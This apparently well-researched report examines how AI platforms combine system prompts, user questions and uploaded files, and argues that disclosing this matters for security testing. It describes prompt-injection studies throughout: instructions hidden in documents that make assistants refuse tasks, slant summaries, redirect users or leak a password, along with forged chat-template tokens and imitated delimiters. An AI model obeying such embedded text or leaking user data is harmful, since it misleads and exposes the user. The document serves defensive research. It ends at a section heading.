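# Disclosing How AI Platforms Combine System Prompts, User Input and Documents: Value for Security Testing

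## Prompt composition and the proposal to document it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that continue a sequence of text. When someone uploads a report and asks for a summary, the company that runs the service (the platform) has to combine its own standing instructions, the person's question and the text of the file into one sequence. This step is called prompt composition, and platforms seldom say how they do it.

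In August 2025, researchers at three Japanese universities and one Chinese university proposed that AI platforms document how they combine system prompts, user input and documents. The proposal came out of an experiment. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, wrote ordinary-looking Word documents, put a single instruction in the middle of each, and uploaded them through the public web pages of seven services: ChatGPT 4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi. They then asked for something generic, such as a summary, and checked whether the reply answered the request or followed the instruction in the file. The victim in this scenario is the user, who uploads a file that someone else prepared, having got it from a colleague or a public site without knowing that it contains an instruction for the AI.

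The instructions had four aims: to make the assistant refuse the task with a made-up error message, replace the summary with an unrelated sentence, send the user to an outside web address, or dismiss the document as outdated and useless, whatever its merits. ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all four. Perplexity followed only the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the first two, and Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed every instruction. The slanted summary succeeded most often, on five of the seven services, and is probably also the hardest to notice because it still looks like an ordinary summary. In a further test, Grok 3 put a password that the tester had typed earlier in the conversation into a link, which it then recommended.

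These products date from mid-2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The results are also less conclusive than the grid of ticks and crosses suggests, because Lian and colleagues do not give the number of trials behind each mark and mention that Kimi's answers varied between identical tests. Newer products still have trouble with uploaded files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) covers 400 trials on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and several coding agents. The trials used Office files, and the prompt for the chat assistants was a plain request for a summary. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the trials. ChatGPT was the most resistant of the four assistants but failed every trial of two of the five attacks. These attacks exploit a mismatch between what a person sees in the open file and what the software extracts from it.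 Lian's plainer instructions exploit a different weakness, so the 64% figure does not show whether they would still work.

Lian and colleagues could only infer how the seven services processed the file, because they saw only the document they sent and the reply they got. They conclude that most systems join instructions, question and file as plain text with no firm boundary between them, and they attribute the successful attacks to this. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper they cite for it is about review-based recommendation, and their own results fit other explanations about as well. Claude may have resisted because Anthropic, its developer, had trained the model not to trust files, because the platform marked the file's text as foreign, or because a filter removed the offending line before the model received it. They suggest that Kimi's inconsistent responses came from either randomness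 in how the model picks its words or the way the platform prepares the input, but they had no way to tell which.

Lian and colleagues address this difficulty in the first of their four recommendations, whose heading calls for standardised "prompt composition APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). They write that platforms "should expose or document" how they combine user input, system instructions and document contents, so that third parties could integrate the services more safely and researchers could evaluate defences more systematically. The proposal takes up two sentences, and the paper's conclusion restates it in half of another. It does not specify a format, an intended audience or a means of enforcement. It also leaves open whether a company should provide an interface that programs can query or a page of documentation, which are quite different requests.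 Unlike the other three recommendations (keeping sources apart, cleaning uploaded files and checking links before displaying them), which would change how a platform works, this one would change only what outsiders know about it, and would not by itself have stopped any of the attacks in the study.

### Why text in a file can act as an instruction

Ordinary software, such as a word processor, does not delete a letter when it opens one containing the words "delete this letter", but an AI assistant might. Explaining why requires a few terms.

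A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a platform or developer puts before the user's messages and that is meant to take precedence over them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of two well-known video game characters. The model should follow the system prompt and refuse.

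For that to work, the input has to carry some sign of who wrote what. The sign is the role, a label on each message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists five: "system" for messages from OpenAI itself, "developer" for those from whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool" for whatever comes back from a program such as a web browser. (The usual sense of "system prompt" is wider than OpenAI's "system" role and takes in the developer's standing instructions too.)

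The roles are ranked in an instruction hierarchy. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) state in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-priority one. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. File attachments, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. By that standard, the user's request for a summary should have taken priority over all of Lian's embedded instructions.

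In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the AI system gets round the ranking by writing an instruction into a document, web page or email. The system later processes the text, and the model follows the instruction. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he compares this with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Engineers fixed that attack by letting the database take commands and data through separate channels, so that nothing in the data can run. A language model has only one channel, because it predicts the next token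 (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, including the platform's rules, the user's question and the candidate's CV. David C thinks there is a good chance that engineers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed the database attack.

Role labels do not provide a separate channel for instructions, because they are tokens too. Developers train models to respect the hierarchy of roles, but training does not enforce it, and how reliably a model follows it depends on the training examples. Chen and colleagues report that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA left out conflicts between two competing goals.

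Measurements inside a model show how weak role labels can be. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activity as it processed web text that was identical except for the role label around it, so the probe could learn only the label's effect. The paper then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With correct labels, the passages in which the model reasons before answering scored 85% on the probe's measure of "this is the model's own reasoning". They scored 83% with every label removed and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text, so the score depended almost entirely on the style of the writing. A probe shows what information is present in a model, which doesn't quite prove that the model's behaviour depends on it, but the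 attack results point the same way. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

When a user uploads a file, the platform usually extracts the text and discards the rest, so the model receives what *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, calls a flattened prompt. The discarded information may have included the best reason to distrust a passage, such as the fact that no human reader could see it.

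### Three things a platform could disclose

A demand that platforms disclose "the prompt" can mean three things. Write *s* for the wording of the system prompt, *u* for the user's question and *d* for the contents of the file. The platform applies some procedure *A* to them and gets the input that the model receives, *R*:

R = A(s, u, d)

A real service has more inputs than these three, such as earlier messages, tool outputs and saved memories, but three are enough for the distinction. The first thing a platform could disclose is *s*, the prompt wording, which often runs for pages and includes instructions such as "answer briefly, do not give legal advice". The second is *A*, the assembly procedure, or the rules that set the order of the pieces, the role each one gets, the markers between them, what happens when a file is too long, and what a filter removes. The third is *R*, the rendered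 prompt, which is the exact sequence of text and special tokens for one request.

Disclosing one of them does not always disclose the others. *R* contains *s*, so a platform that shows someone a complete rendered prompt also shows them its system prompt. Someone who has only *s* cannot tell where the platform put the text of the file. A platform could also publish *A* with the system prompt left blank, saying for example that its own instructions come first, then the file in a tool message, then the question. Lian and colleagues ask platforms to expose *how* they compose the inputs, which most naturally means *A*. A company could therefore grant the request in full and keep every word of its system prompt secret, although "expose" might, at a stretch, include *R*.

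One reason to know *A*, even when the words are the same, is that it can affect how much authority the file has. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that current schemes assign authority by message role, and that a single message can contain several instructions. On a plain reading of the roles, a platform that pastes the file into the user's message gives it the user's rank, while one that delivers it as tool output gives it the lowest. OpenAI's rule that attachments carry no authority is meant to remove this difference, but the model then has to recognise which part of the message was the attachment.

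The other reason is experimental. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models sets of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, keeping the wording fixed and varying only the delivery. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether its reasoning mode was on. When the same instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time. Users cannot see whether two pieces of text are sent in one message or two, yet this often changed which one the model followed. The system role also gave less protection than its rank implies. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was in the system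 (or developer) role than when the same text was a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every configuration tested. By the researchers' keyword count, fewer than 3% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict.

The models tested were from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, the largest with 122 billion parameters. The conflicts involved matters such as file locations and the casing of names, with no attacker. A commercial assistant might be more consistent, but outsiders cannot run the comparison needed to find out unless they know how its prompts are assembled.

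OpenAI's Model Spec, a fourth kind of document, does not explain how ChatGPT combines system prompts, user input and documents either. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and omits details such as internal token formats, which may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It also covers only the model, not the whole product. Its statement that attachments have no authority does not tell readers which role or markers ChatGPT gives to the text of an uploaded file.

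### The parties

Five parties have a stake in whether platforms document how they combine prompts, including the platform, the integrator and the independent evaluator. The platform knows the procedure and decides who else may know it. The integrator, a company that builds its own product on the platform's model, may know little beyond the instructions it wrote. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages into a developer's requests, and that developers may not know of their existence or contents. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the result a "prompt stack", in which several actors' instructions shape one output and no actor can fully see the others' constraints. The independent evaluator is an academic, auditor or public body that tests the platform's defences without working for it. Like Lian and colleagues, it can only submit documents and observe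 the replies.

Users see the least, and some evidence suggests that they mind. *Who Controls the Conversation?* surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. The survey concerned the instructions and their contents, so it is weak evidence that users want assembly procedures disclosed. Most users would have little direct use for those procedures and would benefit, if at all, through integrators and evaluators who use them.

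The last party is the attacker, who can read whatever a platform publishes. In Lian and colleagues' study, the attacker never accesses the victim's account and has no control over the system prompt. The researchers wrote four plain instructions without knowing how any of the seven services composes its prompts, and three of the services followed all four.

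## How a platform combines instructions, a question and a file

Suppose a user attaches a forty-page company report, in PDF, to a chat and types "summarise this report". Whoever prepared the file added a sentence on page 30 telling AI assistants to describe the company's prospects as excellent. The sentence is in white text on a white background, so the user cannot see it. Before the model starts writing the summary, the platform reads the file, decides how much of it to keep, adds material of its own, labels the pieces and turns everything into tokens. The order of these steps varies between products, and some products skip a few. At most of these steps, the platform can lose information about where the hidden sentence came from.

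### Reading the file

A PDF is more like a set of drawing instructions than a text, listing which characters to print, where, and in what size and colour. A language model cannot read these instructions directly, so the platform converts the file into plain text, images of the pages, or both.

Text extraction usually loses more of the evidence. The program copies the white sentence along with the black ones but drops the colour, so all the text from page 30 looks the same. In an image of the page, the sentence stays invisible, as it is to the user. A platform that sends both the text and the image therefore gives the model two conflicting versions of page 30. A model could in principle treat the mismatch as a warning, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mention no such check when they describe their PDF handling to developers.

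OpenAI's *File inputs* describes how the company's API handles files. For a PDF, the API sends both the extracted text and an image of each page if the model can process images. For a Word or PowerPoint file, it sends only the text, without embedded pictures or charts. For a spreadsheet, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary, so the input includes text that neither the user nor the file's author wrote.

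Anthropic's *PDF support* describes much the same process for Claude, which receives an image of each page alongside the page's extracted text. A request can include up to 600 pages, or 100 if the model's context window (the most it can take in at once) is under a million tokens. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models work from page images and, since Gemini 3, also receive the text embedded in the PDF. Google scales very large pages down to 3,072 pixels a side. Gemini receives other file types only as text. Lian and colleagues used Word files, which the OpenAI and Google APIs now reduce to text, so a PDF version of their test might give different results on the same model.

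The same model can get different input from a file through different channels, so knowing which model a product uses is not enough to tell how it reads files. Anthropic has warned developers, for example, that Claude receives only extracted text through Amazon's Converse API unless they switch on citations. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, uses the model's own PDF handling if it has any and otherwise runs the file through a separate text-recognition program. It then passes on at most eight images, or none if the model accepts only text. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* gives one Gemini model a limit of 3,000 pages per file, three times the figure in Google's other documentation. These examples all concern developer interfaces, and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps may read files differently.

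A platform can also clean the text at this point. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening personal AI assistants, strips control characters, zero-width characters and characters that reverse text direction. It also puts a label before any line that begins with a role name, so the model receives the line as quoted material. The white sentence would still pass because it contains only ordinary letters and has already lost its colour.

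### Choosing what to keep

Anthropic estimates that a PDF page holds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so the report would come to 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, not counting images. Many current models can accept that much. A folder of such reports may not fit, in which case the platform has to cut some of the text or select passages.

Platforms usually select text by retrieval. They split the files into chunks, find the chunks that best match the question, and send only those. Cloudflare's *System prompt* describes this process in the company's AI Search product. If the customer turns on query rewriting, a model first turns the user's question into search terms. A second model call then receives the original question, the matching chunks with metadata such as the file name, and a system prompt.

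Retrieval keeps the file name but may lose much of the context. A chunk can arrive without its heading, so that a paragraph from an appendix of unverified customer comments looks like part of the main report. When an assistant ignores the white sentence, outside testers also have to consider that the platform may never have sent page 30.

### Adding the platform's own material

The platform then adds text that the user does not see. This includes the system prompt and may include the date, saved memories about the user and descriptions of the tools the model can call. Cloudflare supplies a default system prompt when the customer provides none, and the customer can read it in the logs.

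Tool descriptions are also instructions, and they may be in the system prompt. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. One of them appends a formatted block to the system prompt that lists each active tool and when to use it. An injected instruction that aims to misuse a tool has to override this block, so a system prompt that is strict about everything else may give little protection. In the study's tests where the attacker wrote to the chatbot directly, stricter system prompts reduced misuse of the bot for unrelated tasks but did not stop attacks on its tools, and sometimes made those attacks more successful.

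### Assigning roles and marking the file

The platform now has text from several authors and has to mark which text came from whom. The sample requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation put the PDF in the user's message, next to the question. Google's sample lists the document and the question side by side and gives neither a role. Anthropic advises developers to place the PDF before the text, while OpenAI's samples place it before the text in some cases and after it in others.

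OpenAI's Model Spec gives attachments no authority, but *File inputs* describes no markers that would help the model distinguish the file from the rest of the user's message.

Some software does not keep the system and user roles separate. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a developer writes a template with separate system and user parts, but the software renders it into a single string and sends that as one user message. The operator's rules and the file's contents then have the same priority.

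Platforms can add their own marks. The best-known approach is spotlighting, a family of methods that Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, which changes untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. In the simplest version, which *RAISED* (2026) explains, the developer adds a notice to the system prompt that tool outputs will appear between two unusual quotation marks and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. The software then wraps every tool response in those marks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, put arbitrary numbers in the delimiters, presumably so that an email could not easily imitate the closing one. At some levels it also put a code between the words of the emails.

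A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Neither method requires retraining the model, though sandwiching lengthens the input each time a tool returns something.

Marks of this sort restore some of the information lost in the earlier steps, but only about the file as a whole. They indicate that all forty pages came from outside, but not that one sentence on page 30 was in white text.

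### From messages to tokens

So far the request is a list of labeled messages. The chat template turns the list into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. As *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains, the template puts a special token at the start and end of each message. Special tokens are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary. The role's name follows the opening token, often as an ordinary word.

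Each special token also has a written form, a short string of characters that someone could type into a document. As a safeguard, only the template is supposed to be able to produce the real token. If a file contains the same characters, the tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) should break them into ordinary tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* treats this as how modern templates work.

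*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that software running chat models often fails to treat message markers in untrusted text as ordinary text. In Qwen3, an open-weight model, the twelve characters of the marker that opens a message can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. vLLM, a common program for running such models, passes the reserved token through even when the characters came from a tool result. A setting in Hugging Face's tokenizers breaks the marker into ordinary tokens, but only if the model's configuration declares it special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the setting does not break up the markers for tool output.

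The request, the served text and the log show the same characters in both cases. A platform that discloses the rendered prompt would therefore have to include the token numbers as well as the text, because they can determine whether an attack works.

### The same request composed in two ways

The table sketches how the request could look in a format like Qwen3's, with the markers described in words. On the left, the platform pastes the report into the user's message. On the right, the model calls a file-reading tool, and the platform returns the report as a marked result.

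| Part of the rendered prompt | File pasted into the user message | File returned as a marked tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Start marker, the word "system", the platform's rules, end marker | The same, plus a description of the tool and a notice that text between two delimiters is data |
| The request | Start marker, the word "user", "summarise this report", forty pages of text, end marker | Start marker, the word "user", "summarise this report", end marker |
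| Fetching the file | Nothing | The model's call to the file-reading tool |
| The file | Already in the request | Tool-response marker, delimiter, forty pages of text, delimiter, closing marker |
| Where the answer begins | Start marker and the word "assistant" | The same |

Both versions contain every word of the report, including the white sentence. In the left-hand version, that sentence is part of a message labelled as the user's, and perhaps only a line break separates the report from the three words the user typed. The right-hand version has three signs that the text came from elsewhere: the tool markers, the delimiters and the notice in the system prompt. Like role labels, all three are only tokens, so the model may still ignore them.

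The right-hand version changes the role, splits one message into several, and adds delimiters and a warning. If it turned out to be safer, nobody could tell from the comparison which change was responsible.

### Filters before and after the model

A platform may check the input before it reaches the model, the reply before it reaches the user, or both. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call these checks input-level and output-level detection. They study jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the rules, but a platform can also filter uploaded files at either point. In their tests of nine defences on 11 models, some defences made the models worse at harmless tasks, and a defence could turn a safe reply into a harmful one.

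*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test platform for prompt injection, distinguishes detection from prevention. If a detector flags the report, the system returns a fixed refusal. A preventive defence tries to produce the right summary anyway, for instance by removing the suspect text first. The user may then get a clean summary and never find out that the report contained an instruction.

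The white sentence would be hard for either kind to catch. *PARSE* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, gives a strong signal for openly unsafe content but cannot detect injected text that imitates the professional document around it. A claim that a company has excellent prospects is normal in a company report, and if the claim is misleading, a faithful summary of the report will be too. Geng and colleagues make the more general point that prompt injection becomes hard to separate from plain disinformation when the attacker's task resembles the user's.

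### Experiments that change one choice

Kaya and colleagues ran the most direct test of the role. In their test, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a product, and the chatbot retrieves a passage that includes a planted customer comment meant to make it search for a competitor's product and show the results. The researchers put the passage in different parts of the input and ran each arrangement ten times on each of 11 models, using three system prompts, with and without tags around the passage. The table shows their total counts across those six conditions for three of the placements.

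| Model | Appended to the system prompt | Separate user message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 60 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 29 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 52 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 60 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 60 | 31 |
| Four other models together | 0 of 240 | 7 | 0 |
| All 11 models | 221 of 660 | 210 | 59 |

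Delivering the passage as a tool result instead of a user message cut the success rate from 32% to 9%. No model followed the comment noticeably more often in a tool result, though several improved very little because they rarely followed it even in a user message. This is about the closest the evidence on roles comes to a general rule.

Appending the passage to the system prompt had no such consistent effect. o4-mini almost always followed the comment in the system prompt and never did in a user message, whereas GPT-4o did the reverse. Kaya and colleagues suspect that more capable models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, whoever wrote them. Appending the passage there also puts it before the customer's question, so both its position and its role change. The 60 runs for each model all use one attack, so the table shows the direction of an effect more reliably than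 its size.

The tool role protects less well against text that imitates a trusted source. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that arrived as tool output and carried a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. The instruction alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. When the page, still labelled as tool output, also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on every model they tested.

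The effect of marking a passage with tags depends on the model. In Kaya's experiment, the OpenAI models followed the planted comment in 13 of 150 runs when the passage was an untagged tool result and in 2 of 150 when it was tagged. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tags coincided with a rise from 10 of 30 to 21 of 30. When the passage appeared under the assistant's role instead, the tags coincided with a rise from 0 of 30 to 26 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kaya and colleagues recommend that all plugins adopt tags, but their Gemini results are a reason to test them on the model in question first.

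*PARSE* describes a related limit of spotlighting, which is effective against injections with an obvious form but doesn't help when the injected text resembles the rest of the document. An attacker may also imitate the boundaries. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) covers 157 cases in which the attacker controls one field of structured data and tries to corrupt another by imitating the characters that separate them. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates of 31% to 43% for JSON, a standard data format, and 33% to 100% for web pages. A language model only estimates where the JSON boundaries are, instead of reading them by fixed rules as ordinary software does.

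The position of text in a prompt affects how models treat it, but the direction of the effect varies. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. The injections succeeded in 57% of cases when placed inside the source document and in 73% when appended to the prompt. Later text therefore seems to have more influence, but Laddha and colleagues found that models mostly follow the first of two conflicting instructions in a message. The two results may be compatible, because text at the end of the prompt is also outside the document and may look more like part of the request.

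*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) varied where in an agent's surroundings an attack appeared while keeping the type of attack fixed. Against GPT-4o, choosing the location deliberately rather than at random raised the success rate from 26% to 35% in one set of tests and from 39% to 77% in another. The effect of location can therefore vary widely between tests, even on a single model.

The cleanest of these experiments concerns the chat template. Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a poisoned tool response is meant to make an agent call a tool chosen by the attacker. The injected text contained forged message markers, which the tokenizer encoded as either reserved or ordinary tokens. The characters were identical, and a control condition accounted for the extra tokens created by splitting a marker. Using ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage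 points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because that model could still identify the forged text as a message by reasoning about it. With the reasoning suppressed, the drop was 50 points.

The change helped on all four model families, and the platform controls it completely. But on three of the four, an attacker who searched for substitutes could still find ordinary tokens that the model represents much like the reserved ones. All four families are also open-weight. An outsider would need the assembly procedure to know how the large commercial platforms encode such characters in an uploaded file.

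Newer models may make some of these choices less important. *Where You Inject Matters* also compared eight agents and found those running on GPT-5.6 and Claude models nearly immune. Attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded 0.6% of the time in coding tasks and never in the two other areas. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were measurably more susceptible. If an attack fails wherever it appears, moving the file to a different role cannot improve the result against that attack. But Geng and colleagues measured high success rates in 2026 against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a near-zero score on one set of attacks does not mean that a model will resist a different set.

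## What platforms publish and what rules require

Outsiders who want to know how a commercial product builds the model's input depend on what the company publishes. The companies that publish anything have mostly published the text of a system prompt.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* listed 29 versions for 17 models, dated from July 2024 to July 2026, with the changes between a model's versions in bold. These prompts apply to the claude.ai website and the mobile apps but not to the API, so they do not describe products that other companies build on Claude.

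The archive lets outsiders see policy changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* notes that Anthropic allowed sexual or violent themes in creative writing if the text did not directly promote harm, then within months forbade graphic treatment of either. Since the Claude 4.6 models of February 2026, each new model has had a single entry. Anthropic says this is because each model ID now refers to one fixed snapshot. But a company can change a prompt without changing the model, so a single entry does not prove that the prompt stayed the same.

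xAI, the developer of Grok, publishes prompts in a public code repository, which records the date of each edit and the lines it added or removed. In July 2025, Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. *Who Controls the Conversation?* reproduces some of the edits that xAI made that month to the prompt for a function called "Ask Grok". On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July, it added much the same permission in milder words. On 15 July, it removed lines about dry humour and vulgarity, and added one requiring answers to come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

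A researcher who tested Ask Grok on 8 July and again on 16 July would have tested two different configurations under the same name. They could see how the prompt had changed from the edit history. They could not tell from it whether the deleted lines caused the behaviour, because xAI could have changed the model or a filter in the same week. Outsiders also cannot confirm that xAI is using the published file.

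OpenAI also edited a prompt as a quick fix after GPT-4o became excessively flattering, but outsiders know about the edit from the company's own account.

One model can also have several prompts. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) compares two that xAI publishes for Grok 4. The chat prompt includes an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a question is meant to force a partisan answer, and the API prompt does not. The chat prompt's file name ends in ".j2", the usual ending for a template with slots that software fills in at run time, so the file may also show a little of the assembly procedure.

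### What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic describes the prompts on its page as "core" system prompts, and leaked versions suggest that Claude receives much more. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four public collections in June and July 2026. Anthropic had published 31 of these. The other 376 are leaks or reconstructions, and the researchers could not verify that they are complete or accurate.

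For five Claude models, the collections hold both an official prompt and a leaked one. The official prompts average about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Safety policy makes up about a third of the official text and 9% of the leaked text, while instructions about tools and protocols make up 17% of the official text and 57% of the leaked text. For four of the models, the leaked file contains between 76% and 94% of the official prompt's five-word sequences, which suggests that these leaks are at least partly genuine. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure is only 38%. A leak may come from a session with many features switched on, so not every user's conversation necessarily starts with 20,000 words of instructions.

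If the leaks are roughly right, Anthropic publishes most of the text in its prompts about values and conduct but little of the text about tools. The tool instructions matter most to someone testing whether a hidden instruction can make the assistant send an email or open a link.

The rest of the collection has a similar balance. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to assign each paragraph to the function its words matched best. It put 58% of the words under tools and protocols, 12% under formatting and 5% under safety policy. The program is rough, and an automated check found that it had classified 35 of 48 paragraphs correctly. A separate keyword count of lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or CRITICAL found 639 about tools and 56 about harmful content.

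Paragraphs mainly about the boundary between instructions and outside content made up only 0.2% of the words. In a smaller sample covering all 62 companies, 35 used at least one of five techniques that the study counts as defences against injection. Most of the 35 relied only on telling the model not to reveal its prompt, which doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a PDF. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each combined at least three techniques, but of the three, only Anthropic had a sampled prompt that tagged outside text as data.

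The study also shows why a dated official record is useful even to people who have the leaks. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average from one official Sonnet prompt to the next. The average change was about 15,000 words in a series of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period. Patsakis and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that the leaks are inconsistent, and warn against reading it as a history of the product.

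### Other kinds of disclosure

OpenAI's Model Spec also has a public version history, and Chan cites three versions from 2025. The Spec contains more than 30 principles, with examples and exceptions, but it describes intended behaviour rather than the input that ChatGPT receives.

Developers of open-weight models release the chat template and tokenizer along with the model, which is how Zhan and colleagues could compare 400 of them. Anyone can look up the markers and role names. But whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt, the file handling and any filters, and may keep all of these private.

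Cloudflare's AI Search gives customers something close to a rendered prompt. It records the inputs and outputs of each model call in the customer's logs, including the system prompt in effect. The logs are text, so they leave out the token numbers. Customers can also see what a prompt lacks by reading it. For example, Cloudflare's sample prompt for generating answers instructs the model to cite its documents and point out contradictions between them, but not to ignore instructions inside those documents.

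The table compares these disclosures. The file entries for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini cover the developer APIs, because how the consumer apps treat files is not established. A company may have documented a "not established" point elsewhere, so it is not necessarily secret.

| Platform | Prompt wording | File handling | Role given to files | Markers around files | Filters | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
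| Claude (Anthropic) | Public for website and apps, apparently without most tool text | Documented for the API | User message in API samples | Not established | Not established | Dated prompts since July 2024 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Not established | Documented for the API | User message in API samples | Not established | Not established | Model Spec only |
| Grok (xAI) | Public for several products | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Dated edits in a public repository |
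| Gemini (Google) | Not established | Documented for the API | API sample gives none | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Open-weight models such as Qwen3 | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides | Message markers public in the chat template; the rest is up to the operator | Operator decides | Not established |
| AI Search (Cloudflare) | Customer can read it in logs | Retrieval steps documented | Not established, but logs may show it | Not established, but logs may show them | Not established | Not established |

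Anthropic and xAI both publish the wording of their prompts with a history of changes, but neither record shows testers whether the app puts an uploaded report in the user's message or in a tool result. The file-handling documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describes PDF conversion in some detail but doesn't show the complete input the model receives.

### American procurement rules

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors may show they are open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents,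 so a vendor can comply without disclosing its system prompt. Officials writing guidance on the order must also avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data.

That guidance came in December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists four things that an agency must request from anyone selling it a language model:

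- an acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, system or data, known as cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

A second list covers items an agency may request if its planned use calls for them, including system prompts and the types of output that safety filters restrict. Under the same list, an agency may ask vendors that sell another company's model to disclose any classifiers, system prompts or filters they have added.

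The vendor gives this information to the agency, and the memorandum does not require either of them to publish it. Agencies often buy through resellers, and the memorandum notes that what an agency can learn in that case depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. In March 2026, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum in the legal publication *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

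The memorandum is of limited use for security testing because it addresses bias. An agency official reading a system prompt under these rules would check how the model handles incomplete or disputed information. A prompt could pass that check even if it left uploaded files unmarked.

### The European code and the AI Act

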